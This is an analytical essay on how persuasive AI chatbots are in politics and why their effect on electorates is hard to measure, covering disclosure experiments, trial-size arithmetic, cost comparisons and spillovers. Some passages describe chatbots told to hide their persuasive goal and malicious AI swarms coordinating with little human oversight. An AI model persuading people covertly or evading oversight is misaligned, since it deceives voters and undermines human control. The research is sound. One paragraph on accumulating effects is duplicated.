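Experiments in 2026 found that the same chatbot can be much more or less persuasive depending on what people know about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with an OpenAI model that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, which was not a meaningful difference. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

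A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their shift was only 6.3 points. They argued back more and were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but they didn't leave the conversation sooner. Because the disclosure contained several pieces of information, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

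This result also bears on a common objection to survey experiments, that participants guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Telling people exactly which position the chatbot favoured halved its effect, when it should have increased the effect if they were mostly trying to please the researchers. This weakens the objection, though some participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted to see them resist. Politeness alone is also a hard way to explain the petition results, because signing meant giving a real name and email address to a campaign group.

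A more general warning may also reduce persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. They estimate that such warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 59%. Adding which side the chatbot would take to the warning made no detectable difference.

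The 48% figure depends on how the researchers combined the results. They also estimated that the warning reduced the change in participants' views by an average of 2.1 points. That is about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning, although the two averages may weight the experiments differently. But the chatbot nearly always argued against a participant's initial view, and people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again. Some of the 8.4-point change may therefore not have come from persuasion, in which case the warning removed a larger share of the true effect.

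A chatbot's political reputation also affects how persuasive it is. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some participants first read that the chatbot was biased against their party. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who abandoned their misconception fell from 34% to 22%. As in the disclosure experiment, people argued more with the chatbot. They also rated it as less persuasive, so in this case perceived and actual persuasiveness both fell.

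A model's persuasiveness can change after an evaluator tests it, even if the model stays the same. A chatbot that seems neutral today may lose influence over half the electorate if its maker becomes associated with one party. Warnings may also become less effective as people get used to them.

These experiments required participants to have at least a short conversation, so they can't show how many people would refuse one. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 3,600 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated contact as less acceptable when its purpose was to persuade, and also when it would come from an AI. In both cases they were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future.

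## From one conversation to a whole electorate

In almost all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot. A campaign has to get their attention first, and Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, predicts in The Spokesman-Review that this will be very hard. The effect on a whole population is a product of five factors, and the experiments mainly measure the third:

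population effect = share reached × share of those who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts × share that survives counter-persuasion

Suppose a campaign invites half of all voters to talk with its chatbot, 1% of them do, and the conversation raises support for a candidate by 10 percentage points. If 40% of the effect lasts until election day and the other side's efforts cancel half of what is left, the effect on the electorate is

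0.5 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01 percentage points

or one voter in 10,000.

### How the uncertainty multiplies

None of the five factors has a precise value. These ranges are roughly what the evidence allows for a large US campaign:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults reached | 15% | 50% |
| Share of those who engage | 0.4% | 2% |
| Effect on those who engage (points) | 2 | 13 |
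| Share of the effect that lasts | 33% | 57% |
| Share that survives counter-persuasion | 25% | 100% |

The figures for reach come from Chen and colleagues. They cite a YouTube estimate that a month of advertisements would reach 42 million people, and they also consider a campaign that reaches half of all adults. The engagement figures come from recruitment tests and texting firms. The effects are measured on different outcomes, from ratings of presidential candidates to support for a tuition policy, so they are only roughly comparable.

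Studies differ in how much of an effect lasts. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave registered voters AI-written material meant to protect them against election misinformation. The material raised their confidence in elections, but the gain was smaller when the researchers surveyed them again one to three weeks later.

The last row is mostly guesswork. Scientific American reported that the Harris and Trump chatbots each moved people towards their own candidate, so their effects should roughly cancel out if their audiences are equal. A value of 25% would be right if the opponent's chatbot worked just as well but had three-quarters as many conversations. The true value could be zero, or negative if the opponent's chatbot had more conversations.

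Multiplying the low values gives an effect of 0.0001 points, or about 270 of the country's 270 million adults. Multiplying the high values gives 0.074 points, or about 200,000 people. The second figure is about 750 times the first, although no single factor varies by more than 6.5 times.

All five factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they are independent, their uncertainties combine on a logarithmic scale in the way that standard errors do:

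√(ln²3.3 + ln²5 + ln²6.5 + ln²1.7 + ln²4) ≈ 3.12, and e^3.12 ≈ 23

The range for the product therefore runs from about 0.0006 to 0.013 points, a factor of 23, if it is to be about as credible as the individual ranges. Even at the top of this narrower range, a trial would need around 270 million people in each group. But the factors probably aren't independent, because a campaign that expands its audience will reach people with less interest in politics, who are less likely to reply.

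*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers focus on how persuasive messages are when the number of people who see them matters more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The petition experiments fit this argument, since the best of the eight strategies was only about 1.5 times as effective as the worst. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to see or engage with the AI.

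### Recruiting people to talk

Chen and colleagues tested this step in February 2025 with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that encouraged people to talk to a chatbot. Over five days, the advertisement reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot, about one for every 260 accounts reached.

In March the researchers advertised a $1 gift card for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 248 took the survey, but 59% of those never replied to the chatbot. The other 102 replied at least once, and 73 of them replied at least twice. The researchers paid for 168 gift cards, so at least 66 people were paid without replying to the chatbot.

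The 73 longer conversations amount to 0.88% of the people who saw the advertisement, close to the texting firms' rate of about 1%. Chen and colleagues then estimated what would happen if 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, saw it. Assuming that each conversation had the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in their survey experiment, they got

130 million × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 votes

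or 0.044 percentage points of the people reached. At the test's prices, this would cost about $4.2 million.

The estimate rests on only 73 conversations, so chance error alone gives it a range of about 44,000 to 71,000. The assumptions behind it matter more. "Votes" here means people who newly support in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, and winning that support is probably easier than changing someone's choice of candidate. The typical participant in the survey experiment sent the chatbot four messages and about 100 words in total, whereas the estimate counts two replies to the Meta chatbot as a full conversation. The researchers add that a university ran the advertisements, and that people respond to universities more often than to other organizations. The estimate also leaves out persuasion by the opposing side.

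### Two trials of the same chatbot

Suppose researchers want to check the figure of 0.044 points. The obvious trial randomizes who sees the invitation and later compares everyone who saw it with everyone who did not. With a standard deviation of 50 points, this requires

18 × (50 / 0.044)² ≈ 23 million people in each group

A second trial could start with people who have already replied to the chatbot. It would randomly give half of them the persuasive conversation and the other half a conversation about something neutral, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with paid participants. The expected effect is now 5 points, and the trial requires

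18 × (50 / 5)² = 1,800 people in each group

The chatbot, the voters and the effect of a conversation are the same in both trials. The first needs almost 13,000 times as many people because more than 99% of its invited group never have a conversation. Their opinions add noise but almost no information about the chatbot's effect. The researchers can't leave them out, because they would also have to leave out the matching people in the uninvited group, and nobody knows who in that group would have accepted an invitation. In the second trial, the researchers randomize only people who have already shown that they are willing to talk.

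In general, if only a share of the group engages, the trial needs 1/share² times as many people:

| Share who engage | Average effect (points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 1,800 |
| 8% | 0.4 | 280,000 |
| 0.88% (paid advertisement) | 0.044 | 23 million |
| 0.38% (unpaid advertisement) | 0.019 | 125 million |

The smaller trial is affordable. At the rates in the paid test, about 410,000 people would have to see the advertisement to produce 3,600 conversations, which would cost roughly $13,000. If a third of the participants skipped the follow-up survey, as in the first Chen experiment, the cost would rise to about $20,000. The larger trial would need 46 million people to answer a survey.

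Researchers can also use the small trial to estimate the effect on everyone who was invited. The trial's estimate of the effect of one conversation has a standard error of 1.67 points. The campaign's records show that 0.88% of those invited had a conversation, so the researchers can multiply both the effect and its standard error by 0.0088. The result is 0.044 points with a standard error of 0.015, as precise as the estimate from the trial with 46 million people.

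This works only if the invitation has no effect on the people who ignore it. An advertisement or text might persuade some of them by itself. A field experiment found that ordinary campaign texts slightly increased turnout, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. The invitation might also annoy people, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the prospect of contact from a persuasive AI made people more inclined to avoid the campaign. If the invitation moved the other 99% by 0.045 points in the wrong direction, it would cancel the chatbot's entire gain. Checking for an effect that small would again take more than 20 million people in each group. The small trial can therefore measure the effect of the conversations, but any estimate for the whole campaign still depends on an assumption that no affordable trial can test.

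### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports almost the same figures from the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. The estimate is not evidence that AI has made persuasion cheaper, though it is easy to misread that way.

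Dividing the cost of a chatbot conversation by the 5-point effect gives the cost per persuaded voter. A conversation cost $3.68 through the unpaid advertisement, or $74 per persuaded voter; $2.64 through the paid one, or $53; and $2.39 on Prolific, or $48. The $53 figure counts everyone who replied at least once. Counting only the 73 longer conversations, which the researchers used for their national estimate, raises it to about $73. Prolific is the cheapest source but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for perhaps 5,500 persuaded voters.

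For video, the researchers used a price of $50 per thousand views, or five cents each. They then assumed that only 1% of the video's 5-point effect would carry over from the survey to real life:

$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

They assumed that 100% of the chatbot's effect would carry over. The 1% was the lowest answer in their expert survey, well below the median of 14%. The researchers chose it because earlier studies had found little persuasion in real campaigns and because experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. That is a cautious assumption about video, but it makes chatbots look good by comparison. Each medium's cost depends heavily on the share assumed:

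| Share of survey effect that carries over | Video | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–120 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The published comparison uses the bottom row for video and the top row for the chatbot. Using the experts' median for video instead lowers video's cost to about $7 and reverses the ranking. Video becomes cheaper than every chatbot estimate once slightly more than 2% of its effect carries over. The two had about the same effect in the survey, but a conversation costs dollars while a video view costs only cents, so the chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much if the same share carries over for both.

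Chatbots should arguably be treated differently from videos. Much of a video's effect disappears in real life because people look away, whereas someone who types replies to a chatbot is paying attention. The low response rate already accounts for people who aren't interested, so applying the full 14% to chatbots may count inattention twice. Some discount still seems necessary because Prolific users may be unusually persuadable, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

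Two other details suggest that video may cost even less than $7. The experts estimated how much of a video's immediate effect would remain after a day of ordinary life, but Chen and colleagues applied that estimate to the effect after five weeks, so their calculation counts some of the fading twice. They also used a price of $50 per thousand views, because campaign professionals said they had paid that much during the 2024 election. Google's own prices for the same kind of advertisement were $2.70 to $8.10.

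The choice of 1% also affects which method can persuade more voters. A month of YouTube advertisements seen by 42 million people would persuade 21,000 of them at 1%, but 294,000 at 14%. The higher figure is about five times as many as the Meta campaign would persuade from an audience three times as large. The researchers' broader conclusion, that chatbots were not yet a much greater threat than existing methods, is therefore better supported than their cost estimates. Better models alone are unlikely to change this soon. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about 1.5 times as effective as an immigration advertisement, far too little to offset a 48-fold difference in cost.

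### AI-written advertisements in the field

A campaign can avoid the recruitment problem by using AI to write ordinary advertisements, which people see without agreeing to anything. Several studies have tested such advertisements on real platforms, but they measured clicks and likes.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had three AI models write advertisements for newspaper articles, tailored to women, men, young adults or older adults. They ran the best advertisements, all for the same article, on Meta's platforms in the UK. They tested three ways of tailoring the text, and none significantly increased the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on the advertisement. Among older adults, adapting the tone and language to their age group reduced that share.

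This is weak evidence that personalization does not work. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people in each demographic group, and roughly a fifth of them engaged. By the usual statistical standard, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, which is about a third more engagement. The comparison was also not properly randomized, because Meta's testing tool divides the audience between the versions, but its algorithm then chooses which people in each part see the advertisement.

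The same study found a clearer effect on who saw the advertisements. When Meta chose the audience, men made up 63% of the people who saw an image with no text. Adding text written to appeal to women reduced this to 54%. Text written for people over 55 instead cut their share of the audience from 14% to 8%. AI-written text may therefore influence a population partly through the first factor in the formula, by changing whom a platform's algorithm reaches.

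Clicks can also mislead on a much larger scale. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 billion views of advertisements on the platform Taboola. It picked out campaigns where the same advertiser had launched both AI-generated and human-made images on the same day. In the raw figures, based on 370 million views, people clicked on AI images in 0.76% of views and on human-made ones in 0.65%, a 17% advantage for AI. The advantage disappeared when the study compared only images within the same campaign and launch date, with a confidence interval from about 19% fewer clicks for AI images to 6% more. AI images that didn't look AI-generated did get more clicks than human-made ones.

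NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) reports that advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts. Telling people that AI had made the advertisement reduced clicks by 31.5%.

But a click shows only that an advertisement made someone curious enough to look. In the unpaid Meta test, fewer than one in ten clicks led to a message to the chatbot. People who already support a cause may be the most likely to click on an advertisement for it, so a version that attracts more of them can raise the click rate without changing anyone's mind. Even if the extra visitors were as persuadable as the rest, 19% more clicks would raise the effect of Chen and colleagues' campaign only from 0.044 to 0.052 points.

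Asking people which advertisement they prefer is no substitute for measuring how they respond to it. In a survey reported in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), participants chose AI-made advertisements over human ones 59% of the time. El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 800 people about advertisements the researchers had run on Meta. Men, women and young adults preferred the versions without personalization, although these had done no better on Meta than the personalized ones. Older adults thought that people like them would prefer the adapted tone and language, although this was the only approach that had reduced engagement in their age group.

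### Real campaigns in 2026

Campaigns in 2026 have held enough AI conversations with voters to run a good trial. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes a Wisconsin campaign in which a political action committee hired Convos to text more than a million voters about a state Supreme Court race. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, and the committee's candidate won by a large margin.

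The result shows almost nothing about the chatbot. If each of the 10,000 conversations had a lasting 5-point effect, the whole operation gained about 500 votes. Randomly texting only half of the million voters would not have helped much. Such a trial can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.3 points, and with 1% of people replying, each conversation would need a 30-point effect to change the overall result by that much. Convos did have several times as many conversations as it needed for the smaller kind of trial, in which half of the people who reply get a neutral conversation. But a campaign has little reason to run that trial in the last weeks before an election, because it would give up the chance to persuade thousands of voters who are willing to talk.

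No published trial appears to have randomized a real campaign's AI conversations and measured their effect on votes. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer than most. It tested a chatbot on social media that imitated deep canvassing, a form of long doorstep conversation that can reduce prejudice, but it measured attitudes towards transgender people, not votes.

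Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment that did not use AI. Researchers identified about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to distrust elections. For over a month before an election, a randomly chosen half received videos, texts, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. The campaign did not increase their trust, but the researchers could measure trust for only about 6,400 people. With a yes-or-no question and no earlier answers to adjust for, a sample that size can reliably detect only effects of about four percentage points or more.

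### Conversations that voters start themselves

The main obstacle in Chen and colleagues' test was getting people to talk. General assistants such as ChatGPT don't have this problem, because their users start the conversation. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, somewhat more than the 8% Pew found in October. Either figure is around ten times the response rate to the paid advertisement.

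This also removes most of the cost, because the chatbot's 48-fold cost disadvantage against video came entirely from recruitment. Generating a conversation cost Chen and colleagues about five cents, the same as their estimate for a video view. If people come to the chatbot without advertising, persuading one voter costs $1 if the full survey effect carries over and $7 if 14% of it does, the same as for video.

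Suppose 8% of voters consulted an assistant that consistently favoured one candidate, and support among those users shifted by a lasting 5 points. The effect on the whole electorate would be 0.4 points, more than Biden's margin in Arizona. A lasting shift of 5 points is probably too high for a presidential race. If the lasting effect on votes is nearer one point, as it was on ratings of the candidates, the effect on the electorate falls to 0.08 points, and a trial that included non-users would need seven million people in each group to detect it.

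*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will consume little political news even if AI use is widespread, and argues that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. The low response to campaign chatbots supports this. The argument is weaker for AI assistants, because someone can want help filling in a ballot without being interested in political news.

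But an assistant that nobody has told to persuade may not favour either side. In a study of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, Stanford researchers gave some participants an AI voter guide based on nonpartisan data. The people who used it reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party, and a closer match between their policy views and the candidates they chose. Such a guide could lead some people to switch from the Democrat to the Republican and others to switch the other way, changing many votes but barely changing the totals.

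## Effects that spread, build up or stay hidden

A voter who gets a recommendation from an AI voter guide may repeat it to a spouse who has never used one. If the voter is in a trial's treated group and the spouse is in its control group, researchers will treat any resulting change in the spouse's views as something that would have happened without the AI. Even unlimited participants wouldn't solve this problem, because people in the control group would still live among the AI's users.

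### People who influence each other

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message. Without the pictures, the message had no measurable effect.

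The message also affected people's friends. For each close friend who saw it, a user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers estimated that close friends together raised a typical user's likelihood of voting by 1.8 points, while the user's other Facebook friends made no difference. In total, they estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through friends.

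Comparing turnout in the two groups would have missed most of this. Because 98% of users saw the message with pictures, people in the control group had almost as many close friends who saw it as other users did. If the estimates are right, the control group's turnout also rose by nearly 1.8 points, and the 0.39-point difference between the groups was less than a fifth of the total effect.

The figure of 280,000 is much less certain than the size of the trial suggests. When Bond and colleagues simulated a message with no effect on friends, chance alone produced estimates between −1.3 and 1.2 points. With that much noise, the true number could be between roughly 90,000 and 480,000 votes. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017) and found a direct effect of 0.24 points. Each person the message mobilized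 brought along about two friends, compared with between four and five in 2010. Neither experiment involved AI or measured whom people voted for, so the results show that spillovers can be large, but we can't tell from them how far a chatbot's arguments would spread.

A small example shows how spillovers distort a trial. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot raises a person's support for a library tax by 4 points. Hearing about it from friends adds up to 2 points more, depending on how many of those friends have had the conversation. A trial gives the chatbot to a random half of a town:

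| | Own conversation | Through friends | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated half | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Control half | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone, if the whole town used it | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The trial's estimate is 5 − 1 = 4 points, although giving the chatbot to the whole town would raise support by 6. If a quarter of the control group also tried the chatbot after hearing about it, that group would gain another point and the estimate would fall to 3. Spillovers can also make an estimate too high, for instance if people are irritated by their friends' new enthusiasm and become less supportive.

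### Campaigns that cancel each other

Rival campaigns create a different problem, because a trial can correctly measure what a chatbot does for one party and still say nothing about its effect on the result. Suppose the Blue and Red parties are tied, and each has a chatbot that wins it one percentage point among the voters it contacts. Blue's share of the vote is then:

| | Red has no chatbot | Red's chatbot contacts everyone |
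|---|---|---|
| Voters Blue does not contact | 50% | 49% |
| Voters Blue contacts | 51% | 50% |

Blue measures a one-point effect in either column, so it has good reason to keep its chatbot. But if both parties contact everyone, the result is 50–50, the same as with no chatbots. Real campaigns will rarely be so evenly matched, and the side with the better model or the bigger budget may keep some of its advantage.

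The petition site Change.org provides some evidence of what happens when everyone gets the same tool. In 2023 it fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before doing so in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to compare trends in the two sets of countries. They estimated that AI generated more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool. The median petition became 49% longer, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters also found petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive on average.

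The petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to 1.3, so the tool may have made no difference or helped slightly. Competition could explain the lack of added support, since a more persuasive petition doesn't stand out when all the others have improved too. But readers may have disliked how similar the petitions were, or the wording of a petition may matter less than how many people its writer knows. It isn't possible to tell from the study which explanation is right.

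### Taking away a whole platform

Researchers can get closer to measuring the effect on society by removing more than one campaign's messages. In the deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to give up their accounts before the 2020 US election. The researchers asked a randomly chosen 27% to stay away for six weeks for $150, and the rest for one week for $25. The six-week group stopped seeing political advertisements on the platform, as in the ad-removal trial, but also news, friends' posts and the campaigns' unpaid posts.

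Leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of recent news and their political participation, mainly online activities such as posting about politics and signing petitions. It had no significant effect on turnout, with a confidence interval of about 1.6 points in either direction. Trump's net vote against Biden fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.6, but this narrowly missed the threshold for significance after correcting for testing several outcomes. Opinions of Trump also changed very little, which is a reason to doubt that so many votes changed.

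Because both campaigns used Facebook, the experiment measured their combined effect. A result of zero could mean that neither campaign influenced anyone or that their effects cancelled out. Allcott and colleagues note that their estimate is consistent with Trump's campaign having used Facebook more effectively than Biden's.

Even this experiment did not measure what would happen without Facebook, because each participant left a platform that almost everyone else still used. Friends could still tell participants what they had read there, and journalists could still report on it. Closing Facebook might also change which stories news organizations cover, and the researchers warn that their results leave out such effects. A study that paid people to give up ChatGPT before an election would have the same limitation.

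### Randomizing whole regions

Researchers can capture spillovers by randomizing places instead of people. If the campaign's chatbot contacts everyone in some regions and no one in others, friends who live near each other will usually be in the same group.

The price is a large loss of precision. Voters in the same region tend to resemble each other, so each additional voter from that region provides less new information than a voter from somewhere else. For statistical purposes, the sample shrinks by a factor of

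1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people per region and ρ is their similarity, defined as the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between regions. Suppose researchers randomize 200 regions of 50,000 voters each, and ρ is 0.01. Then

1 + 49,999 × 0.01 ≈ 501, and 10,000,000 / 501 ≈ 20,000

Ten million voters therefore count as only about 20,000, or 10,000 in each group. With a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, the minimum detectable effect is

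3 × 50 × √(2 / 10,000) ≈ 2.1 points

A ρ of 0.01 means that a typical region's vote share is about 5 points away from the average, which is a small difference by the standards of American counties.

Adjusting for past votes makes small effects much easier to detect, because past votes predict most of the differences between regions. If the adjustment cuts ρ to 0.0005, the unexplained differences between regions are only about 1.1 points. The ten million voters then provide as much information as about 385,000 independent voters, and the minimum detectable effect falls to about 0.5 points, which is still more than Biden's margin in Arizona.

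Adding more voters in the same regions would add almost no precision. With a million voters in each of the 200 regions, the trial would include 200 million people but have an effective sample size of only 399,000. The trial needs more regions instead. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 4,700 regions of 50,000 voters, or 234 million people, more than have ever voted in a US election.

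Researchers can also measure the spillovers by treating nobody in some regions, half the voters in others and everyone in the rest. Any difference between untreated people in the half-treated regions and people in the untreated regions would come from spillovers. But dividing the same regions into three groups reduces precision further. The design also misses influence that crosses regional borders, such as national news coverage of something a chatbot said.

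### Changes that take years

Social media and AI could affect people too slowly for any of these trials to detect. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one, has grown in the United States by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If one platform had caused that entire increase at a steady pace, its effect over the five weeks when the two groups in the deactivation experiment differed would be 0.002 standard deviations. A trial would need 4.4 million people in each group to detect an effect that small.

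How large a slow effect eventually becomes depends on how much of it people retain. Suppose an assistant shifts its users' opinion of a policy by 0.02 points a week on a 100-point scale. If 95% of the accumulated shift carries over from each week to the next, the total approaches

0.02 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.4 points

Suppose AI-generated messages shift average opinion by 0.02 points each week, and 95% of the accumulated effect carries over to the next week. The total effect approaches 0.4 points. If 99% carries over, it approaches 2 points, five times as much. But after four weeks, the two totals would be 0.074 and 0.079 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a four-week trial would need more than 300 million people in each group to tell these totals apart.

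People may not notice such influence. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that AI-written history summaries can subtly shift readers' opinions even when the facts are accurate and the question was neutral. Writing assistants may have a similar effect. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) cites earlier research in which opinionated suggestions influenced people's attitudes, sometimes without their realizing it. These studies make it plausible that such effects build up gradually, but they don't show that this happens.

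Measuring opinions of candidates and policies would also miss changes in trust. Once people know that much of what they read online may come from AI, they may stop trusting any of it, including what real people write. That could affect people in the control group as much as those in the treated group. Tracking trust over time requires a baseline from before generative AI, which often nobody collected. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 articles and reports about the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, all through one-off laboratory studies.

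AI could also change which topics people discuss. If chatbots drew a whole country's attention from housing to immigration, people in both groups of a trial would talk more about immigration, so comparing the groups might not reveal the change. Tracking topics over time wouldn't show whether chatbots caused it, because events also affect what people discuss with AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics became more common in AI conversations when the result of a US presidential election came in, even outside the United States.

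### When everyone is exposed

Someone who never opens a chatbot may still read AI-written posts, emails and news every day. A trial that keeps one group away from chatbots therefore compares people with more exposure to AI with people who have less. The measured difference between the groups could be close to zero even if AI had changed both a great deal.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) found possible signs of such a change on Reddit's largest political forum. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, but the comments became less hostile. Hostility also fell in comments that the researchers classified as written by humans, and they suggest that polite AI-assisted comments may have changed how other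 users behaved.

The evidence for this is indirect. ChatGPT became available to the whole forum at once, so there was no comparable group without it. The researchers had to infer who used it from signs such as long comments and predictable wording, so some comments they counted as human may have been AI-assisted. ChatGPT also appeared just after the 2022 midterms, when political arguments might have cooled anyway, although the researchers' tests suggest the election doesn't explain their results.

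### Outages, bans and staggered launches

An accident or a legal dispute sometimes creates the missing comparison group. Researchers call this a natural experiment. Italy lost access to ChatGPT from March 31 to April 28, 2023, because of a privacy dispute. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study ChatGPT's effect on software developers by comparing those in Italy with those in France or Portugal. Because the dispute had little to do with party politics, the ban is also unusually suitable for studying opinions.

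An effect on opinions would be much harder to find, though. Suppose a tenth of Italian adults had used a chatbot that shifted their support for a party by one point. Losing the chatbot would have changed the party's national support by 0.1 points, whereas a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Bigger polls would not solve the problem, because a national ban is like a regional trial with only one treated region, and Italian and French opinion might have moved differently that month even without the ban.

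A ban can also have political effects of its own. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026) examined Brazil's 2024 ban on the social network X and found that people responded very differently depending on their politics. Posting fell sharply, but not to zero, among the 7,471 politically engaged users it tracked. Comparing Brazil before and during the ban would therefore mix up the effects of less exposure to X, a change in who was still posting, and people's anger or satisfaction about the ban.

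Outages are less political but usually last only hours, which is probably too short to change many opinions. An outage on the morning of an election might be an exception, since it would affect people who had planned to ask a chatbot how to fill in their ballot. Researchers would also need accurate records of who lost access. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) warns that commercial estimates of web traffic may not capture sudden changes, such as those during the Google and Bing outages of May 2024.

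Staggered launches are more promising because companies control them. Change.org confirmed the dates on which each country got its tool, so Corpus and colleagues knew who had access, though they couldn't reliably tell who had used it. They still relied mainly on one comparison country, but adding New Zealand and India gave similar results. A company that launched a feature in hundreds of randomly chosen regions would be running a regional trial, with the precision calculated above. None of these natural experiments measured whether AI had changed anyone's vote.

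### Exposure that researchers cannot see

All of these methods require researchers to know roughly who encountered the AI, and some of the people running persuasion campaigns want to keep that secret. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, the research company Graphika found accounts from a China-linked campaign posing as US voters on X, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

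A covert message can also reach people who never see the original. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated some of its claims. Suppose such a story lowers a candidate's support by 6 points among everyone who hears it, and a third of the people who didn't see the video hear the story from a chatbot. Support among those who didn't see the video then falls by 2 points overall, so comparing them with those who did gives an effect of 4 points instead of 6.

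Private conversations with chatbots are hidden because usually only the user and the company can see them. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that evidence on how people use chatbots for politics, and with what effect, is hard to find. Outside researchers would need the companies' data to get much better evidence.

Researchers cannot reliably recognize unlabeled AI-written text once it is posted. People can remove or fake watermarks. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates discussions on the messaging service Telegram, notes that detectors have limited reliability on short posts in several languages. It also cites a test in which bot detectors trained on older data became less accurate on a simulated network run by language models.

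Even when researchers know who used an assistant, they may not know which model it was. The two versions of GPT-4o whose persuasive effects differed by more than three points had the same name. If, halfway through a study, a company replaced a model that moved people by 6 points with one that moved them by 2, the estimate would be about 4 points, which is wrong for both models.

### Coordinated AI accounts

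Several of these problems would occur together if one operator ran thousands of AI accounts that behaved like independent people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, coordinate towards a goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight.

Some tools for mass AI persuasion already exist. Deepfakes appeared in several countries' 2024 elections, and *TeleTwin* cites a documented case of a botnet powered by language models. But a botnet is not necessarily a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from AI personas that people still largely direct.

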